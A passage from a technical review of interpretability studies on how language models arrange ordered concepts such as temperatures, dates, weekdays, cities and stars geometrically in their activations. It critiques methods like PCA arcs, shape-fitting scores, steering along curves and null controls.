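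Although the concept's values can be relabelled freely, relabelling the distances between activations can change the shape they form. For example, three points on a straight line might be 1, 1 and 2 apart. Taking square roots gives 1, 1 and 1.41, which are the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the line now bends at the middle point. Choi and Weber measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could separate them, and this accuracy can't exceed 1. In Gemma it averaged above 0.9 at every layer, so near and far pairs received similar distances, which could bend a straight arrangement. They report that their main findings also hold with cosine distance, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole V shape.

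Changing the labels doesn't affect a PCA of the same activations, but the mix of texts matters, as it does for numeric grids. Suppose three levels of intensity lie at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ on the half circle. The second component captures the bend, and its share of the variance depends on how many texts come from each level.

| Share of texts at the low, middle and high levels | Variance on the second component |
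|---|---|
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 9% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 25% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 47% |

Bhalla and colleagues kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance when they steered along their curves. If most of the texts were extreme, as in the first row, following that rule would leave only one component, and the bend would be lost. Rated collections of ordinary text may instead have most of their items in the middle, as in the last row.

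Running PCA on one centroid per level gives each level equal weight, but the researcher still has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. Dividing a rating scale into equal bands is no better justified than any other division, because a different scale would move the boundaries. The researcher only needs to know the order of the texts to fill the largest gaps between neighbouring centroids, as in a numeric grid, and can also merge levels whose centroids nearly coincide.

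## How is the shape measured and tested?

Most shapes first appear in a plot of two or three principal components. Such a plot shows an arc for almost any ordered set of values, so researchers need other measurements to tell whether the arc reflects the model's geometry or is an artifact of the method.

### Why PCA draws arcs

Suppose a model represents 100 temperatures along a staircase. Each step from one temperature to the next is one unit long and at right angles to every other step. The path doesn't bend around any centre or lie in any plane. The distance in activation space between two temperatures $s$ steps apart is $\sqrt{s}$.

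PCA still produces an arc. If $t$ runs from 0 for the coldest day to 1 for the hottest, the first component is proportional to $\cos \pi t$ and the second to $\cos 2\pi t$. Because $\cos 2\pi t = 2\cos^2 \pi t - 1$, the second component is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance.

The waves appear because the similarity of two temperatures depends only on the number of steps between them. Let $C(s)$ be the dot product of two points that are $s$ steps apart. A principal component is a pattern over the values that keeps its form when we multiply it by the matrix of dot products. For the pattern $\cos kj$, where $j$ counts the steps, this multiplication gives

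$$\sum_{s} C(|s|)\cos k(j+s) = \Big[C(0) + 2\sum_{s \ge 1} C(s)\cos ks\Big]\cos kj.$$

The terms for $s$ steps up and $s$ steps down add to $2\,C(s)\cos ks \cos kj$, where the factor $2\,C(s)\cos ks$ doesn't depend on $j$. The result is exact on a closed loop with a whole number of waves. On an open range, the values near the ends lack neighbours on one side, which shifts the waves slightly.

Statisticians have known this pattern for decades as the horseshoe or arch effect. Ecologists, for example, see it when they compare the species at sites along a mountainside. Nearby sites share many species and distant sites share none, so the plotted sites form an arch even though altitude only increases.

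With a small sweep, the staircase is hard to distinguish from a true half circle. With three values, the distance from the middle centroid to the line joining the outer two is half that line's length in both shapes. With five evenly spaced values, the distance between neighbours is 0.38 of the distance between the ends on the half circle and 0.50 on the staircase. The five-value staircase also has a third component, which the half circle lacks.

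The half circle that Tiblias and colleagues found for historical events and the U shape that earlier studies found for written years may show only that activations are more similar for close years than for distant ones.

### Ripples

A related effect can make a curve ripple. Gurnee and colleagues built a toy model with 150 unit vectors arranged around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to those further away. When they kept only the five leading dimensions, the circle developed ripples. The cosine similarity between two vectors had originally fallen to zero and stayed there as the distance between them around the circle increased, but now it oscillated around zero, which they call ringing.

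We can work out the size of this effect. The five dimensions hold a constant, one pair of waves that goes round once per circle and another that goes round twice. If each vector is similar only to its closest neighbours, all five have almost equal weight, and two vectors separated by an angle $\theta$ have the cosine similarity

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

This is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.25 at about 104 degrees and 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle.

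Ripples may be an artefact of projection, which discards the dimensions that kept distant vectors at right angles. Alternatively, the model may pack the values into a few dimensions, where ripples keep neighbours distinct. Gurnee and colleagues favour the second explanation and support it with a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, in which each point attracts its six closest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve without any projection. In three dimensions, they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the published plots of colours and dates.

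Computing the similarities from the full activations distinguishes between the readings. Gurnee and colleagues report ringing among the average activations for different character counts, the weights of their probes, and the directions of their learned features. This favours efficient packing, because on the staircase the dot product between two points (after subtracting the overall mean) only falls as they move apart.

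The share of variance is weaker evidence of a compact curve. Six components capture 95% of the variance of the character-count averages, but six components also capture 91% of the variance of a 150-step staircase, which uses a new dimension for every step.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Tiblias and colleagues developed supervised multidimensional scaling to score how well a proposed shape fits. Ordinary multidimensional scaling takes a table of distances and finds points that have those distances. The supervised version starts from the distances the labels would have if the proposed shape were right. For labels $y$ between 0 and 1 and $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$, the ideal distances $d_{ij}$ include the following.

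| Shape | Ideal distance |
|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ |
| Logarithmic line | $\lvert\log y_i - \log y_j\rvert$ |
| Half circle | $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta))$ |
| Clusters | 0 for the same label, 1 for different labels |

For example, 1 January and 1 October are 0.75 apart on the line. On the circle they are 1.41 apart, the same distance as between 1 January and 1 April. The method then has four steps.

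1. Put the squared distances $d_{ij}^2$ in a matrix $D$ and convert them into dot products with $B = -\tfrac{1}{2}HDH$, where $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the mean of each row and column.
2. Take the leading eigenvectors $V_m$ of $B$ and their eigenvalues $\Lambda_m$. The rows of $Y = V_m\Lambda_m^{1/2}$ are the ideal positions of the prompts. Tiblias and colleagues used $m = 3$ dimensions.
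3. Fit a linear map from the activations to these positions. With $X$ as the centred activations, the map is $W = Y^\top X(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}$, where $\alpha = 0.1$ discourages large weights.
4. Apply $W$ to held-out activations $x_i$ and compute the stress,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, where $S$ is the stress, so a higher score means a better fit. A map that sent every activation to the same point would have a stress of 1 and a score of 0.

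The fitting step is an ordinary linear probe whose targets are positions on a shape. The method is distinctive because the researcher can repeat this step for every shape on the same activations and compare the scores.

### What shuffled labels rule out

A linear map with thousands of weights can fit patterns in noise, so Tiblias and colleagues repeated the analysis with shuffled labels. In one test, they labeled each prompt about a duration with the duration and the starting date, then fitted a flat surface. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score was 2.17 with the true labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones. In the other two models, the scores were 2.59 and 2.60 with the true labels, and 0.51 and 0.52 with shuffled ones. The p-value for each model was 0.031, or 1/32, the lowest possible value for a one-sided test of this kind with five pairs of scores.

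They also shuffled the labels for the best shape in each of their other temporal tasks. The scores dropped, but not to zero, and how far they dropped depended on the shape. This is to be expected. If the projected points are random, with distances $e$ that have nothing to do with the ideal distances $d$, and have the best possible overall size, the stress is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\bar{e}^2}{\overline{e^2}}\cdot\frac{\bar{d}^2}{\overline{d^2}},$$

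where the bars are averages over pairs. On a circle, for normally distributed points, the two fractions are 0.79 and 0.81, so the stress is 0.36 and the score is 1.01. The table compares this calculation, for evenly spread positions on each shape, with the scores from shuffled labels.

| Shape | Best score for random points | Range with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic line | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.52 |
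| Half circle | 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| Circle | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Four clusters | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.00 |

For the time-of-day prompts, the circle scored about 1.21 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.04 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the true labels, and 0.99 and 0.98 with shuffled labels. A score near 1 is therefore not evidence of a circle. For the prompts about how often something happens, the true labels scored 2.9 to 3.5 higher than the shuffled ones.

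Comparing raw scores between shapes is also risky because their floors differ. For historical events in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the half circle scored 0.16 higher than the straight line, while on random points it scores 0.28 higher. This advantage may shrink when the fit is good, but the researcher should still compute a separate floor for every shape, not only for the one that scores best.

Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations are related to the values. The staircase would pass this test easily, because shuffling destroys its order. To claim a particular shape, a researcher also has to show that the activations match it better than ordered paths with no special form do.

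### Why rival shapes score closely

For dates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.21, the half circle 2.04 and the straight line 1.73. The circle should have a much larger lead over shapes with two ends, since a half circle puts 31 December as far as possible from 1 January. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are often close. In ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, the best shape for most tasks was not reliably better than the shapes ranked second to fourth.

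The 500 random resamples separated the best shape from all the others in every task except one. But resampling adds no new prompts, so if the test counts each resample as another observation, enough resamples will make even a tiny difference significant. The circle's score for dates has a standard error of 0.004 over 500 resamples, which means single resamples vary by about 0.09. The circle leads the half circle by about twice that amount, so its lead looks plausible but much less certain than the standard error suggests.

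The exception was a task with only two labels, warm months and cold months. Six of the seven shapes received exactly the same score, because two points fit a line, a half circle or clusters equally well. A binary contrast set can't distinguish these shapes either.

The linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a single path can fit many shapes. On the staircase, where every step has its own direction, one linear map turns the 100 points into an exact straight line, another into an exact half circle and a third into an exact logarithmic line. Which shape ranks first then depends on noise. This is a simpler explanation than the one Tiblias and colleagues suggest, that a model may hold several valid representations at once. A high score shows that a later layer could recover the shape with a linear readout, but the activations themselves may not have that shape.

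The claim would be stronger if $W$ could only rotate, project and uniformly scale the activations, so that it couldn't stretch one shape into another. Reporting how much of the variance between centroids lies in the fitted dimensions would also strengthen it. A circle describes the representation well if it holds 80% of this variance, but is only a small part of the representation if it holds 2%.

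The comparison with clusters is also flawed, because at most four points can be equally far from each other in three dimensions. The method can therefore represent four seasons as clusters but not 365 dates. In a sweep with many values, the low score for clusters partly reflects the choice of $m = 3$ dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues varied $m$ from 2 to 10 and found that it mattered much more for clusters than for the other shapes, but 365 equally distant dates would need 364 dimensions.

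### Distance along the curve

A researcher can also measure distances along the curve, without fitting a particular shape, and check whether they are proportional to the distances between the concept's values. Modell and colleagues predict that they will be, whatever the curve's shape, as long as the curve is continuous and cosine similarity falls smoothly with the squared distance between nearby values.

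They test the assumption about cosine similarity by plotting each pair's similarity against the squared distance between the two values. When that distance is near zero, the points should fall on a single decreasing curve. Points for distant pairs don't have to, and for dates they did not.

The other test checks the prediction itself. Modell and colleagues connect each point to its $K$ nearest neighbours, using the smallest $K$ that keeps all the points connected. For the years in GPT-2 small, $K$ was 10. The length of the shortest route between two points in this network approximates the distance between them along the curve. In OpenAI text embeddings of 365 dates, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates, counted around the year. The evidence for colours around the colour wheel was weaker.

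If two distant parts of a curve pass close to each other, the network may wrongly connect them. One such connection can ruin the measurement because many routes then pass through it. Modell and colleagues say that a researcher often has to remove these connections by hand, and a researcher doing so may be tempted to remove the ones that spoil the expected result. Modell and colleagues also had to project the text embeddings onto a few principal components before the distances matched, although the remaining components also had visible structure. The match therefore holds for part of the representation, and a researcher should report how it changes with the number of components.

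The staircase would also pass the route test, because its steps are all the same length. To distinguish it from a smooth curve, a researcher can compare the distance across one step with the distance across two. The second distance is about twice the first on a smooth curve with small steps, but only 1.41 times the first on the staircase. Noise in the centroids also lowers this ratio, so the comparison needs many prompts per value.

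### Finding a shape among other features

These methods work best when the variable dominates the activations, as it does in a fixed template. In ordinary text, the variable may contribute little compared with everything else. Modell designed the Manifold Probe for this case and tested it on the release dates and places mentioned in earlier studies of Llama 2-7b.

An ordinary probe predicts the value $z$ itself. The Manifold Probe first searches for the function of $z$ that the activations predict best. It chooses a function $f$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

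$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(z) - w^\top x - b)^2\right],$$

where $f$ must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that it can't simply be constant. It then looks for the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A penalty on sharp bends keeps the functions smooth. In the second stage, the method regresses the activations on each function $f_k$ to find the direction $u_k$ that goes with it. The estimated curve is

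$$\hat{\phi}(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z).$$

This works if the value is independent of the other content. The average activation for a given value is then $\phi(z)$ plus a constant, and the other features act as noise. Real titles don't quite meet this condition, because the mix of songs, films and books has changed over the decades, and so have the words in their titles. Part of the estimated curve could reflect those changes.

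Modell used half of the data for fitting and half for testing, and kept adding functions until the $R^2$ on the test half stayed below zero. The number of functions with a test $R^2$ above zero is a rough count of the dimensions that a linear readout can use. For 17,381 places in the United States, three functions of location were much easier to predict than the rest, and the best of the three was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, many of them each picked out a single state.

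Modell estimates that the method might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models, because the sample has to be large compared with the number of activation dimensions. A sweep of 150 prompts is far too small unless the researcher first reduces the activations to a few principal components. A designed sweep rarely needs the method, because within-context centring already removes most of the other content.

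### Spheres for cities and stars

Any shape with a distance formula can enter the comparison, including a surface. For their prompts about cities, Tiblias and colleagues compared a flat map, a cylinder and a sphere. The sphere places a city with latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$ at

$$(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

and measures straight-line distances through the globe. A fourth candidate used the shortest distances along the Earth's surface.

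The sphere scored highest in all three models, with 2.29 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 2.14 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2.25 in gemma-2-2b-it. Surface distances came second with 2.12, 1.98 and 2.07, and the flat map scored about the same as them or lower. But the floors differ here too, since random points would score about 1.4 on the sphere and about 1 on the flat map for places spread evenly over the globe. The published shuffled-label scores don't include the cities, so the sphere's lead of about 0.2 over the flat map is weak evidence that the models represent a globe.

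*Sky sphere representation in language models* reports a stricter test. The researchers put 188 objects (85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) into 25 templates such as "on star maps X lies beside". They kept the first eight principal components of the activations at the last token and fitted a linear map from them to positions on a sphere. They left out one object at a time, with all its prompts, and predicted its position from the others.

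In six of the seven models, the predictions explained up to 65 to 85% of the variance, and the median error at the best layer was between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing. Leaving out whole objects prevents the map from learning a separate position for each name.

They also checked the sphere against a flat star chart with right ascension and declination, the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude. The two maps are hard to tell apart because declination is almost the same as the sphere's vertical coordinate. But a flat chart has a left and a right edge, so it puts stars at 359 and 1 degrees of right ascension far apart even though they are close together in the sky.

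To use this difference, the researchers computed the squared distance between every two objects in the activations. Squared distances add up over perpendicular coordinates, so they could write the table of squared distances as a weighted sum of one table per coordinate,

$$M \approx \beta_x M_x + \beta_y M_y + \beta_z M_z + \beta_{\mathrm{RA}} M_{\mathrm{RA}} + \beta_{\mathrm{Dec}} M_{\mathrm{Dec}}.$$

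The weight for right ascension was zero or negative, while the sphere's two horizontal coordinates had clearly positive weights. This rules out the standard flat chart in those eight components, but not a cylinder, which also joins the chart's two edges. Stars near the celestial pole would distinguish a sphere from a cylinder, because they are all close together on a sphere but spread around the rim of a cylinder.

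The sphere depended on the prompts. The researchers started with more varied templates and kept the kinds that gave better results, all of which are about what is near the object. With generic templates, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the same eight components predicted almost nothing. The next word after the chosen templates is often the name of a neighbouring object, so part of the sphere may come from prompts about neighbouring objects having similar answers.

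The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly in this test. But when the researchers asked it directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. So a missing shape doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The other models that reason before answering were similarly precise when asked directly, while the positions read from their activations were off by 12 to 21 degrees, so it is unclear what they use the sphere for.

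### How word statistics can produce the shapes

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the fall in similarity with distance to how often words appear together in text. January appears near February more often than near June, and any other month likewise appears near the next month more often than near the one five months later. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount doesn't change how often they appear together.

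They prove what follows for word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from pairs of words that appear close together. The dot product of two vectors is approximately

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words appear near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each word. If this ratio depends only on the distance between the months, the earlier calculation applies and the principal components are waves.

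For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that the association falls roughly exponentially with distance, as $e^{-s/\sigma}$. If positions around the year run from −1 to 1, the pair of components with $n$ waves per year has a variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The circle is the pair with $n = 1$, and the ripples are the pairs with higher $n$. For any $\sigma$, the second pair has more than a quarter of the variance of the first, so the theory never predicts a perfectly flat circle. This fits the month circles that curve up and down in a third dimension.

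A range of years has two ends, so its components are sines and cosines, the first of which spans about half a wave. The first two components again form an arc. Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations from a large language model, and reported excellent agreement in both.

Good agreement with the curves doesn't show that co-occurrence is the cause, because any process that makes similarity fall steadily with distance gives nearly the same waves. On a full sphere, for instance, the leading components are typically the sphere's three coordinates, so stars that share neighbours in the text could produce a sky sphere even if the model hasn't learned any astronomy. The night-sky researchers raise this possibility and leave it open.

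Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appear together from the training text, and the months still formed a circle in word embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that also depend on the season. If "snow" appears near both December and January, it links the two months even when they never share a sentence. The result supports a broader version of the theory, in which a hidden variable such as the time of year affects much of the vocabulary. A researcher therefore can't rule out the statistical explanation by counting how often the values themselves appear together.

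The theory's prediction for short distances differs from that of Modell and colleagues. Under an exponential fall, the squared distance between two nearby values is proportional to the number of steps between them, as on the staircase. Modell and colleagues assume a smooth peak, for which the distance itself is proportional to the number of steps. Comparing the distance across one step with the distance across two can therefore test both theories. But a model with few available dimensions would leave out the shortest waves, which would make the curve smooth at the finest scale in either case.

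### Null datasets to build beside the main one

A null dataset goes through the same analysis as the main sweep but lacks the structure the researcher hopes to find. Some null datasets require new prompts, while others require only a simulation.

1. Shuffled values: give all the prompts for one value the label of another, and refit every candidate shape. Moving whole groups is stricter than shuffling single prompts, because the fit can still learn where each group lies.
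2. Simulated staircases: build paths with as many values as the sweep and a random direction for each step, then add the scatter measured around the real centroids. In thousands of dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles. An arc that looks the same here is no evidence of a special shape.
3. A noisy straight line: place simulated centroids on the line between the two real extremes, with realistic spacing and scatter, and count how often the analysis reports a bend.
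4. Unrelated words: put as many assorted nouns as there are values into the template, in an arbitrary order. If the analysis of the main sweep tried several shapes, layers or numbers of components and kept the best, it should do the same here.
5. The same numbers in another role: fit every candidate shape to the bus-number sentences as well.
6. Fixed word vectors: analyse the vectors that the model stores for the tokens, or word2vec embeddings of the same words. If the shape is already there, the later layers need not have built it.
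7. An untrained copy of the model: run the original prompts through the same architecture with random weights. Any shape that appears comes from the tokens and the architecture, since this copy has learned nothing about temperature.

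## Does the curve between sampled values mean anything?

A curve fitted through centroids passes mostly through activations that no prompt in the sweep produced. If the curve between centroids is meaningful, prompts with in-between values should produce activations close to it. Inserting an activation from that part of the curve should also make the model behave as if the prompt had an in-between value. The days of the week are the best-studied test case, but studies of them have reached different conclusions.

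### Finding the weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circle without designing prompts for it. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions like the one in the character-count study. They grouped directions that pointed similar ways, kept only one group's contribution to each activation, and examined the resulting shape. In GPT-2, three of the groups formed circles, one of weekdays, one of months and one of 20th-century years. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first held an overall intensity that changed the circle's radius.

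To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at the token "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day.

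Engels and colleagues also found that the activations gathered at seven corners of the circle, with nothing between neighbouring days. To test whether activations could fall in these gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next one. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but they plotted no phrases unrelated to time as a control.

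### Smooth steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues used steering to make a stronger case for continuity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and computed the centroid of the last token's layer-28 activations for each answer. They fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, through all seven centroids.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the output distributions, which had one entry for each of the seven day names and one for all other words, and then fitted a spline through the seven averages. If steering along the first curve produced outputs close to the second, they counted those outputs as natural.

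For each pair of days, they steered through 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the same two centroids. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along straight lines, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. The total departure from the output curve was 0.34 for the curved paths and 0.93 for the straight ones. They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages, and on average over the four tasks, straight paths departed 2.8 times as far as curved ones.

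They also searched for activations that would produce the points on the output curve. For weekdays, the path they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42.

These results show that a curved path controls the answer better than a straight one. They are weaker evidence about the path between neighbouring days, because the output curve is also interpolated there. The "natural" output halfway between Wednesday and Thursday is a blend interpolated from the spline, not an output the researchers observed in response to a question.

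Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves, but they measured these distances only between the seven days. If both curves pass through the days in the same order with roughly equal steps, the correlation will be high regardless of the curves' shapes between days.

Bhalla and colleagues steered age and colour in the same way as temperature, moving in straight lines between the centroids of 5 to 10 equal bands. They tracked the probabilities of "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly" for age, and of the colour names from "red" to "purple" for colour. The probabilities changed smoothly in both cases.

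Temperature is a better candidate for a continuous curve than the weekday because the prompts include values between the centroids. With 150 temperatures, each band contains 15 to 30 of them on average, so the path between two centroids runs through a region with real activations. The colour path is less certain because each band of hues mixes light and dark colours, and the average of points spread across a bowl lies off its surface. Bhalla and colleagues also describe the changes as smooth without measuring how even they are, and evenness was the disputed point for weekdays.

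### Steps around the circle

Gupta and colleagues tested the weekday curve directly, fitting it in the same way but to plain statements instead of questions. They steered at the weekday's token in layer 2 and observed the effect at the final full stop, in both the next-word probabilities and the layer 28 residual stream.

Equal steps around the curve had very unequal effects on the output, which hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Because the network is a continuous function, any continuous path produces a continuous change in the output, so both sides could call their result smooth at a fine enough scale. Their results differ in whether the change is spread evenly or concentrated between the days.

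Steps in the output probabilities alone would be weak evidence. Suppose Thursday's score minus Wednesday's score rises evenly along the path, and we ignore all other words. The table shows the probability of Thursday for two sizes of this rise.

| Position on the path | Scores differ by −2 to 2 | Scores differ by −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 12% | 0.2% |
| One quarter | 27% | 5% |
| Halfway | 50% | 50% |
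| Three quarters | 73% | 95% |
| Thursday | 88% | 99.8% |

The second column of probabilities looks like a step, although the scores change at a constant rate in both columns. A model that is confident about each day would therefore produce stepped probabilities even if it represented the days continuously. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring the residual stream, where they found the same steps, which became sharper from layer to layer.

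They then measured sensitivity, which is how much a very small change to the layer-2 activation changes the activation at layer 28. Earlier studies found that activations from real text often sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, so sensitivity should be higher between days if those stretches are unnatural. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

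| Model | Changes along the curve | Changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

On a map of the area around the curve, the insensitive regions in Llama formed seven spokes running out from the centre, one through each day of the week. *Spokes, not a Ring* takes its title from this pattern.

The first column of ratios adds little to the evidence for steps, because the output has to change somewhere on a path from one day to the next. The second column is a more independent test of whether the in-between activations are unnatural, and its ratios are small. In GPT-2 XL there is almost no difference. So the steps are well supported, at least in two models, but the sensitivity results are only modest evidence that the model never produces the in-between activations.

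Steering changes the scores of the day names so much that those names could have caused the whole pattern. When Gupta and colleagues excluded them from the output, the pattern weakened but still had seven peaks.

### Clock times between two days

If the circle represented time continuously, midnight between Monday and Tuesday should lie halfway between the two days. Adjacent days are a seventh of a circle apart, or about 51 degrees, so a phrase such as "late on Monday" should move the activation by up to 25 degrees.

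Gupta and colleagues put 22 clock times into the sentence "It was {time} on {day}". As mentioned earlier, the times shifted the days by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases shifted them about as much.

The model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle. The first principal component of these activations separated the hours and was at an angle of 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the hourly averages lay outside it.

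A steering experiment led to the same conclusion. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model predicts an hour. If position on the circle encoded time, moving the activation at "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day would change the predicted hour by about 12. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. A shift of the same size along the difference between activations for late and early phrases, with the part along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its direction.

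When prompts name in-between times, the model represents those times along another direction. This is the strongest evidence against a continuous circle because it doesn't depend on how we interpret sensitivity.

### Uncertainty between two days

The curve between Monday and Tuesday could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. This would fit the smooth steering results, where steering halfway between two days splits the output probability between them rather than producing a time near midnight.

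Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", using all 21 pairs of days in both orders. They varied the balance between the two days in five steps, from "always" for the first and "never" for the second, through "sometimes" for both, to "never" for the first and "always" for the second. They then read the layer 28 activations at the final full stop.

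As the balance between the two days became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence pointed clearly to one day. Their angle from the nearest weekday hardly changed, at 0.19 days against 0.22. When the sentence pointed more to the second day, most activations lay along the line from the centre to that day and moved outwards again.

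Moving inwards could also suggest a simple blend of the two days' activations, so it is worth working out what a blend would look like. On a regular circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two days is at a distance from the centre of

$$\cos\left(\frac{180^\circ}{7}\,k\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of days between them. This is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. A blend would therefore move inwards by 10, 38 or 78%, depending on the pair, and its angle would be halfway between the days. The measured activations did neither.

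The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, the case that matters most, because the two groups of points were too close together to separate cleanly. The clearest results come from days two or three apart. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, but the difficulty with neighbouring days remained.

Natural text didn't fill the gaps between weekdays either. The web excerpts ending in a weekday formed seven separate clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of each context.

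### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments differ mainly in where the researchers steered. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, the output changed in steps when they steered at "Monday" in layer 2 and smoothly when they steered at the answer position in layer 28. After layer 28, the model has only a few layers left and turns the activation into word scores almost directly, so an activation between Wednesday and Thursday gives a mixture of their scores. After layer 2, the model has many layers left in which its output can settle on one day.

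The two positions also represent different days. One represents the day named in the question and the other represents the day the model is about to output, so a smooth path between two outputs doesn't imply a smooth path between two inputs.

The prompts also matter, because after a question that calls for a weekday, nearly any activation on the path will produce some mixture of day names. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks whose output is the concept itself. But the steps appeared with both kinds of prompt, so the question format can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

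Finally, the researcher chooses the path between the seven days, because the points themselves don't determine it. On a regular circle of radius 1, a straight segment between neighbouring days passes 0.10 inside the arc at its midpoint, and a spline in many dimensions can differ from both. High sensitivity between two days could mean that the model has no representation there, or that the researcher drew the curve in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues concede this, and add that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

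They also tested only one concept, days of the week, and its values are discrete. English has no day between Monday and Tuesday, so the result is weak evidence about temperature, age or colour, where prompts can supply the values in between. It does show that a neat circle with smooth late-layer steering isn't enough to establish a continuous variable.

### Arithmetic that bypasses the circle

A model might not even use the order of the days around the circle when it calculates. To find the day three days after Wednesday, it could rotate the activation three-sevenths of the way around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) looked for this rotation in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition instead.

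For "What is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens around layer 18 at the last token. A circle of weekdays was detectable in every layer at the token that names the day. At the last token, a circle for the answer was reliably detectable only from layers 22 to 25 onwards, after the addition.

Their best evidence comes from copying part of the activation from one prompt into another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. The model never answered these prompts with a month.

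The sums 9 and 21 both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of months. The copied activations for these two cases produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Even when the model answered wrongly, copying often revealed that it had computed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

The model represents the sum with repeating patterns of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, like those in the studies of ordinary numbers. None of these lengths is 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

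Changing a day's position on the circle changes the answer, as described earlier, but later layers may use the position only to identify which day the question names. That would require seven distinguishable points, but not the curve between them.

The finding covers only one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model turns the sum back into a day or month. The finding suggests labelling each prompt in a sweep with both the final answer and the sum before the cycle restarts, and including questions that go round the cycle more than once. If a researcher labelled prompts only by answer, they would average the activations for sums of 9 and 21, because both give September.

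### Sampling and predicting the gaps

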